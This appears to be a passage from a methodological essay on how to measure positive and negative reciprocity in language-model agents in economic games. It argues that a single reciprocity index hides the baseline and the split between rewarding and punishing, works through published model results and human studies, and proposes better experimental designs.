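Teo tried four names for the same sanction. Groups of agents running the largest model contributed 8.0 tokens in the final round when the prompt called it a "punishment", 7.5 when it was a "deduction", 5.9 for "points" and 5.5 for a "fee". The harshest word did not lower contributions, but these figures don't show how often the agents used the sanction under each name.

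An experimenter could separate wording from reluctance to harm by asking about the same low ultimatum offer in four ways.

| What the model reads | Rejecting means | A preference for inaction favours | A preference for "no" favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The split goes ahead only if you accept. Will you accept? | "No", doing nothing | Rejecting | Rejecting |
| The split goes ahead unless you block it. Will you block it? | "Yes", acting | Accepting | Accepting |
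| The split goes ahead unless you block it. Will you let it stand? | "No", acting | Accepting | Rejecting |
| The split goes ahead only if you accept. Will you let it lapse? | "Yes", doing nothing | Rejecting | Accepting |

A model that is reluctant to harm the proposer should accept at about the same rate in all four cases. If the rate changes with the default or with the answer, a bias explains at least part of the model's acceptance rate.

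Payoff reasoning is another possible cause. Rejecting 2 out of 10 in a game played once earns nothing, so a model trained on a lot of game theory may take the money. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) offers some support, since models in its repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games often failed to act on an explicit moral context, especially when doing so was costly. Liu's results point the other way, because the models punished a dictator once, anonymously and at a cost, though they earned nothing by it.

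To tell payoff reasoning from a reluctance to harm, experimenters should make harm profitable. A model that considers only its own payoff would destroy 5 of a partner's points to gain 2, while a model reluctant to harm would not. The test should include both neutral and unkind partners, because a model might refuse to harm an innocent partner but be willing to harm one who had cheated it.

Models may also punish rarely because they almost always cooperate and, like Llama 3.3 70B's agents, have hardly anybody to punish. Two models that each punish one free rider in ten are equally willing to punish, but if one meets 10 free riders in a session and the other meets 60, the first will punish about once and the second about six times. High initial cooperation can also hide positive reciprocity, as it may have done with Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a scripted free rider to every group would give all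 models the same provocation. Making cooperation more expensive until models help a neutral partner only about half the time would make it possible to see whether they help a kind partner more.

The role a prompt assigns may also matter. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated participant a persona before the game began, and a model playing an ordinary person may punish where a model playing a helpful assistant would not. An experimenter could test the same model with no assigned role, playing for itself, advising a person, and acting for a client who wants to get even. If it refuses to punish only as an assistant, alignment training may have taught it how an assistant behaves rather than a general reluctance to harm others, which would be the better explanation if it refused in every role.

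How a model reaches its answer can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias fell when a model stated a moral principle or reasoned step by step before deciding, and rose when it gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. Reasoning first also made models more likely to choose action in both versions of a dilemma, so it partly replaced one bias with another. The same model may therefore give different results in experiments that demand a one-word answer and in those that allow reasoning.

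### How likely is the hypothesis?

Alignment training probably (perhaps 70% likely) makes most models more generous to partners who have done nothing yet. Teo's comparison supports this directly, and the altruism that Cheung and colleagues found is consistent with it. The main reason for doubt is that some recent small models hardly cooperate at all, so later training can evidently outweigh or undo the effect.

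There is a roughly even chance that alignment training also makes models reluctant to pay to punish. Omission bias is a plausible mechanism, and most models in the public goods game rewarded far more than they punished. But Liu's models punished readily, and neither Teo nor Cheung and colleagues measured how much a model would pay to punish before and after training. The hypothesis would be much more likely if costly punishment fell after training in several model families, under all four wordings of the offer. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if costly punishment did not fall, or fell only when the prompt makes accepting the default.

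The hypothesis is almost certainly wrong if punishing means withholding cooperation. Most aligned models stop cooperating with a partner who defects, and many do so more reliably than they return kindness.

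## Why can a single reciprocity score mislead, and what should replace it?

To find out whether alignment training changes rewarding, punishing or both, an experimenter needs a separate measure of each. It is tempting to use one number instead. Affonso gives every model a reciprocity index, the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected:

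reciprocity index = *p* − *q*.

Perfect tit-for-tat has an index of 1, and an agent that cooperates more with defectors than with cooperators has a negative index. Any agent whose choices do not depend on the partner's last move has an index of 0, so the index is the same for an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects. The index also cannot distinguish agents that reward cooperation from agents that punish defection.

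### Splitting the index

Let *b* be the agent's baseline, the probability that it cooperates with a partner who has been neither kind nor unkind. Then

*p* − *q* = (*p* − *b*) + (*b* − *q*).

The response to kindness is *p* − *b*, and the response to unkindness is *b* − *q*. The baseline cancels when the two are added, so the index doesn't depend on it.

Suppose two agents both cooperate after 90% of cooperative moves and 10% of defections, which gives each an index of 0.80. The first cooperates with 85% of neutral partners, so kindness raises its cooperation by only 5 percentage points and unkindness lowers it by 75. It is mainly a punisher, though it punishes only by withholding cooperation. The second cooperates with 15% of neutral partners, so the two effects are reversed and it is mainly a rewarder.

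Affonso does not split the index this way, but the published figures are enough to do so if a model's first move serves as the baseline. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others, which are percentages.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 (*b*) | *p* | *q* | Index | Response to kindness | Response to unkindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 | −7.2 | 95.5 |
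| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 79.9 | −11.3 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 | −9.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 | −17.5 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.4 | 0.3 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | −0.3 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6's high index reflects only its withdrawal of cooperation. None of the nine models for which Affonso reports round-by-round figures cooperated noticeably more after kindness than at the start. The largest increase was 0.3 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

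Judged against their opening moves, these models punish and never reward, but an opening move is an imperfect baseline. Suspicious tit-for-tat, one of the fixed strategies in Affonso's experiment, differs from ordinary tit-for-tat only in defecting in the first round. By this baseline, the ordinary version responds only to unkindness and the suspicious version only to kindness, although both react identically to a partner's moves after the first round.

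The last round also distorts the comparison because it can lower *p* but not *b*. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round 10. If its partners cooperated about as often in round 9 as earlier, its *p* before the last round was about 71%, and its response to kindness was about 8 points instead of 0.3. That is still far smaller than its response to unkindness.

A one-off game against a partner who has had no chance to be kind or unkind would give a better baseline, because the agent would have no strategic reason to open with cooperation.

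### Equal scores, different outcomes

The index does not determine how much a pair of agents will cooperate either. The long-run cooperation rate of two identical agents is *q* ÷ (1 − index), so with an index of 0.883 it can be anything from 0%, when *q* is 0, to 100%, when *q* is 0.117.

Two agents with the *p* and *q* of Claude Opus 4.6, 0.928 and 0.045, would cooperate 38% of the time in the long run. Raising both probabilities by 6.2 percentage points, to 0.99 and 0.107, would leave the index at 0.883 but increase cooperation to 91%. With the payoffs used earlier, each agent would earn 1.91 a round instead of 1.38. The gap is smaller in short games. Over ten rounds that start with mutual cooperation, the less forgiving pair would cooperate 76% of the time and the more forgiving pair 97%.

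Several pairs of Affonso's models have similar scores but very different long-run rates. The last column shows the rate that the formula gives for two copies of each model.

| Model | *p* | *q* | Index | Long-run cooperation between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 79.9 | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 7.4% | 63.3 | 20% |
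| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.0% | 5.9% | 29.1 | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 | 32% |

DeepSeek R1 has a reciprocity index of 28 and Gemini 3 Flash has one of 83. Yet two copies of DeepSeek R1 would eventually cooperate with each other far more often than two copies of Gemini 3 Flash, because the DeepSeek copies would recover from defections and the Gemini copies almost never would.

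These rates are calculated for hypothetical pairs that play forever with fixed probabilities, but the models played ten-round games. The estimate for Gemini 3 Flash also rests on only five or six cooperative choices. Twice as many would double its long-run rate to about 3.5%, which would not change the ranking.

### Response or habit?

Even an agent that ignores its partner can have a high index. Suppose an agent repeats its own last move 90% of the time, whatever the partner does, and plays against tit-for-tat. The partner's last move copies the agent's move from one round earlier. If the partner has just cooperated, the agent cooperated two rounds ago, and it will cooperate now with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the partner has just defected, the probability is 0.18. The agent's index is the difference, 0.64.

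This matters because language models do seem to have such habits. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

One remedy is to compare the agent's behaviour only after rounds in which it made the same move. *SODE* (2026), which analyses social behaviour in language model agents, defines a "conditional cooperation drop" as the agent's cooperation rate after both players cooperated minus its rate after it cooperated and its partner defected. For the agent that repeats itself, both rates are 0.9, so the drop is correctly zero.

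However, the drop is still a single score that leaves out the agent's baseline cooperation rate. *SODE* interprets a low drop as a failure to stop cooperating with exploitative partners. But an agent that cooperates 5% of the time after mutual cooperation and 2% of the time after being exploited also has a low drop, and it is clearly not too trusting.

A second remedy is to have the partner's moves follow a random script that does not depend on what the agent does. Any link between the partner's last move and the agent's next one must then come from the agent's response. But a partner that cooperates at random half the time gives the agent little reason to cooperate. Two other kinds of partner would be more informative. One usually cooperates but defects in a few randomly chosen rounds, which shows how the agent treats an isolated defection. The other usually defects but occasionally cooperates,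 which shows whether the agent cooperates in return.

Other researchers report the whole pattern of responses instead of a single score. *CoopEval* (2026) shows how often each model chose each action after each action by the other player, in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) calculates how often an agent cooperates, given how much its neighbours cooperated in the previous round and whether the agent itself did. The resulting pair of curves can show whether an agent responds gradually to kindness or only when almost everybody cooperates.

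### Separating reward, punishment and general cooperation

*Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Bell, Mieth and Buchner, 2017) uses a multinomial processing tree to estimate all three quantities from one kind of game. This model treats each choice as the end of a branching path and estimates how often people take each branch.

Their participants played two games with partners who were photographs of faces, with behaviour assigned by a computer. In the first game, participants had to invest 30 cents and then saw whether the partner cooperated, in which case they gained 10 cents, or cheated, in which case they lost 10 cents. In the second game, they chose whether to cooperate with each of these partners and with some new ones. If they refused, they neither gained nor lost money.

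On meeting a former cooperator, a participant returns the cooperation with probability *R*₊. Otherwise the participant falls back on a general habit and cooperates with probability *A*, which Bell and colleagues call the cooperation bias. On meeting a former cheat, the participant refuses with probability *R*₋ and otherwise falls back on the same habit. With new partners there is only the habit. The three rates of cooperation are therefore

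with a former cooperator: *p* = *R*₊ + (1 − *R*₊) × *A*,

with a former cheat: *q* = (1 − *R*₋) × *A*,

with a new partner: *b* = *A*.

Rearranging these gives *R*₊ = (*p* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*) and *R*₋ = (*b* − *q*) ÷ *b*. Each score is the change in cooperation as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. In the earlier example, the agent with a baseline of 0.85 raised its cooperation by 5 points after kindness, out of a possible 15, so its *R*₊ is a third. Its *R*₋ is 0.88. The agent with a baseline of 0.15 has an *R*₊ of 0.88 and an *R*₋ of a third.

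The equations also show what the index measures:

*p* − *q* = (1 − *A*) × *R*₊ + *A* × *R*₋.

The index is an average of positive and negative reciprocity, weighted by the agent's general readiness to cooperate. Almost all the weight falls on negative reciprocity for an agent that cooperates with nearly every stranger, and on positive reciprocity for one that cooperates with hardly any. Two agents with identical *R*₊ and *R*₋ can therefore have different indices just because one cooperates with strangers more often.

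Bell and colleagues ran three experiments. The last column of this table follows from their estimates.

| Experiment | Partners or instruction | *A* | *R*₊ | *R*₋ | *p* − *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 students) | Smiling | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1 | Angry | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 (144 students) | Smiling | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Angry | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
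| 3 (33 students) | No special instruction | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Told to ignore the first game | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, a smile raised the cooperation bias but did not significantly change either kind of reciprocity. In the second, participants had to choose in the first game between investing 15 and 30 cents, which made them think about how far to trust each face. They then responded more strongly to behaviour that contradicted the face, such as cheating by a smiling partner or cooperation by an angry-looking one (*p* = 0.01). The index in this experiment is almost the same for smiling and angry partners, 0.17 and 0.19, even though negative reciprocity was stronger than positive reciprocity with smiling partners and weaker with angry ones.

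In the third experiment, some participants learned that the computer had assigned the partners' earlier behaviour at random and would do so again. Reciprocity nearly disappeared, but the cooperation bias, the general habit of cooperating, did not change significantly. This is the main evidence that the model's parameters measure different things. The model's perfect fit to the data is not evidence of this, because the model estimates three parameters from three rates and will fit almost any result.

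Unlike in the moonlighting game, negative reciprocity was not reliably stronger than positive reciprocity in any of the experiments. But participants here could only refuse to cooperate with a cheat, not pay to harm one, and returning kindness did not require a sacrifice. Somebody interested only in money would cooperate with a partner likely to cooperate again, gaining 10 cents, and would refuse a likely cheat. The third experiment suggests that many participants reasoned this way, since they largely stopped reciprocating when past behaviour no longer predicted anything. *R*₊ and *R*₋ in this game therefore measure how people use experience to choose partners at least as much as they measure gratitude and resentment.

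The estimates also describe groups rather than individuals. Each participant in the first experiment met only 12 partners of each type, such as smiling cheats, so one person's cooperation rate for a type has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to tell whether the same people have a high *R*₊ and a high *R*₋. A language model can make thousands of such choices, so its cooperation rates can more easily be estimated precisely. But the reciprocity model cannot describe an agent that cooperates less after kindness than with strangers, because *R*₊ would be negative, and it gives no estimate of *R*₊ for an agent that always cooperates with strangers.

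### What counts as neutral?

A baseline can be the agent's usual behaviour towards a stranger, but it can also be a standard for judging the partner. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, use the second kind of baseline in a model of people, firms and AI agents that cooperate and compete at the same time. In their formula,

response = ρ × tanh(κ × (partner's cooperation now − partner's recent average)).

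The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1, so even an extreme act provokes a limited response. κ determines how quickly the curve flattens, and ρ is the agent's sensitivity to this partner. The curve is symmetrical, so an improvement and a deterioration of equal size provoke equal and opposite responses. A single ρ covers both kindness and unkindness, which is the one-trait hypothesis again.

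Judging partners by their own recent record can favor a less cooperative partner over a more cooperative one. Suppose one partner has been cooperating at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rises to 0.4, while another has been at 0.9 and slips to 0.8. The formula gives a positive response to the partner at 0.4 and a negative one to the partner at 0.8. A partner who never cooperates soon counts as neutral. An experimenter who used this baseline would conclude that an agent ignores steady exploitation, when in fact the neutral point had moved.

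Pant and Yu avoid part of the problem by multiplying the response by trust, which falls three times as fast as it rises. Unkindness therefore matters more than kindness in the full model, but this difference comes from trust and cannot be seen from an agent's ρ alone. Low trust also weakens the response to further unkindness, so an agent that a partner has cheated many times barely reacts to being cheated again. That may be realistic for somebody who has given up on a partner, but it also means that the same agent can look vengeful early in a relationship and indifferent later.

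ρ is also not a fixed property of an agent, because it grows with how much the agent depends on the partner. When this effect has the strength that Pant and Yu call moderate, an agent that depends half as much on a partner is only about a third as sensitive (0.5 to the power of 1.5 is 0.35). Pant and Yu simulated the model with 15,625 combinations of parameters and found that it nearly always produced cooperation, punishment and forgiveness. This confirms that the equations work as intended, but does not test whether one coefficient describes real agents.

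### Does a model have one score at all?

A reciprocity score describes a disposition only if it stays roughly the same under changes that should not matter. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games in five languages, with a prompt describing a criminal interrogation in which players try to keep their penalties low. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Like changing the currency, this should not affect anyone's choices in standard game theory.

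| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok 4.20 was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. The models also moved in different directions, so their average changed less than three of the individual models did.

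These are cooperation rates, not reciprocity indices, but the strategies also changed. Han and colleagues compared each game with four textbook strategies, including always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. As the penalties grew, GPT-5.4 Nano's play moved from resembling always defecting towards resembling always cooperating. An agent that switched completely from one to the other would have a reciprocity index of 0 both before and after. The comparison is rough, because most games did not match any of the four strategies exactly.

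Instructions about character also had unstable effects. The prompt described each model as either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when described as cooperative, but Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 still cooperated more when described as selfish.

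Han and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the models sometimes misread penalties as gains. A selfish player who made this mistake would choose the cooperative option, because it carries the larger number whatever the partner does. If so, some of the measured cooperation came from misreading the payoffs, and a reciprocity score calculated from it would be meaningless. Any measurement of reciprocity should include questions with one obviously correct answer, such as de Melo and colleagues' harmony game, to check that the model understands the payoffs.

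### A better measurement

An experimenter could measure both kinds of reciprocity with a variant of the moonlighting game. The agent starts with 20 tokens. The partner moves first and can take 5 or 10 tokens from the agent, give it 5 or 10, or do nothing, so a gift and a theft can be equal in size. The agent can then spend up to 10 tokens on the partner. Each token spent adds three tokens to the partner's earnings or removes three. The game ends there and the two never meet again, so the agent has nothing to gain by spending.

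The agent chooses a number between −10 and +10, where positive numbers mean helping and negative numbers mean paying to harm. The table shows four imaginary agents.

| Agent | After a gift of 10 | After nothing | After a theft of 10 | Reward score | Punishment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarder | +9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Withdrawer | +9 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Punisher | 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 |
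| Mixed | +7 | +4 | −2 | 3 | 6 |

The reward score is the agent's spending after a gift minus its spending after nothing. The punishment score is its spending after nothing minus its spending after a theft. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated partner is 9 tokens for all four agents, so using that gap as a single score would not distinguish them.

Zero on this scale separates withholding help from costly punishment. The withdrawer goes from +9 to 0 and saves nine tokens, while the punisher goes from 0 to −9 and gives up nine tokens. The mixed agent's punishment score of 6 consists of four tokens of withdrawn help and two tokens spent on harm. The experimenter should report these two parts separately. Spite would also show up in the middle column.

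Three variations would make the scores easier to interpret. Having a random device choose the partner's act in half the games would show how much of the response depends on intentions. Using acts of 5 as well as 10 would show whether the response grows with the size of the act or follows a rule, as the models' punishments did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Varying whether the agent removes one, three or six of the partner's tokens for each token it spends would show whether it treats its own tokens as worth keeping.

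The experimenter should ask each question many times and in many wordings, and adding wordings matters more than adding repetitions. Suppose a model's reward score has a standard deviation of 2 tokens across wordings and 3 tokens between runs.

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total runs | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 5 | 160 | 0.43 |

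Repeating the same eight wordings ten times as often barely improves the estimate, but spreading the original 160 runs over 32 wordings reduces the standard error by more than 40%. The wordings should differ in the names and order of the options, whether the numbers are gains or losses, the scale of the numbers, the language, and the role the model plays.

To calculate the uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole wordings, not individual answers. Han and colleagues similarly resampled whole games, because the ten rounds of a game depend on one another. Ignoring this dependence can make a score look much more precise than it is. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's *p* is based on 469 responses from only 72 games. If responses within a game have a correlation of 0.5, the true margin of error is almost twice the one calculated by treating them as independent.

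Each score then needs its own interval and its own measurement of the baseline. The experimenter should also publish the average responses, so that other researchers can calculate differences, shares of the available room or any other measure they prefer. An agent that will meet the same partner repeatedly should also play against the scripted partners described earlier, because one-off games do not show how it treats a partner who lets it down once.

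### What a correlation would mean

With two reliable scores, researchers can test whether agents that reward more also punish more. In people, they do this by comparing individuals. A language model can provide at least three kinds of data for such a comparison, each suited to a different question.

A correlation across models shows whether models that reward more also tend to punish more. It is the closest equivalent to a correlation across people, but there may not be enough independent models to estimate it. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Affonso's 25 models are too few for either, even before allowing for the similarity of models from the same company.

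A correlation across prompts shows whether the wordings that make one model reward more also make it punish more. It can have the opposite sign from the correlation across models. Suppose competitive wording makes every model reward less and punish more, while the models that reward most on average also punish most. The correlation would then be negative across wordings and positive across models. Pooling all the answers would give a mixture of the two, whose size would depend on how many wordings and models the experiment included.

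The correlation between positive and negative reciprocity is even harder to interpret if the prompts differ only in the persona the model is asked to play. A model that plays a thousand imaginary people may make the grateful ones vengeful because its training text describes people that way. The correlation would then be evidence about common beliefs, and perhaps about people, but not about the model's own disposition when it acts for a user.

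Repeated runs of one model on one prompt are not different individuals. If each run is a separate conversation, the differences between runs are random, so rewarding and punishing should be nearly uncorrelated across runs. If one conversation contains both choices, the model can see its earlier answer and may try to be consistent with it, which would create a correlation that is weak evidence of a lasting trait.

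### When one score is enough

The index is the right measure for a partner who wants to know whether they would gain by cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis implies that a selfish partner in a long game gains by cooperating if the index, *p* − *q*, is greater than the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. With an index of 0.883, the benefit has to be more than about 1.13 times the cost. With DeepSeek R1's index of 0.279, it has to be more than about 3.6 times the cost. Neither the baseline nor the split between rewarding and withholding affects this calculation.

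The index also determines how fast two similar agents recover from a mistake. It is enough for a designer who wants to know only whether an agent can be exploited or how long a disturbance will last. A designer who wants to know how much the agents will cooperate needs *p* and *q* separately. Knowing what an agent does to people who have wronged it requires a measure of costly punishment, which the index does not include.

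One score would also be enough if the reward and punishment scores were so closely correlated that either could stand in for the other. This should be tested for each group of agents, and it was not true of the people in the German panel.
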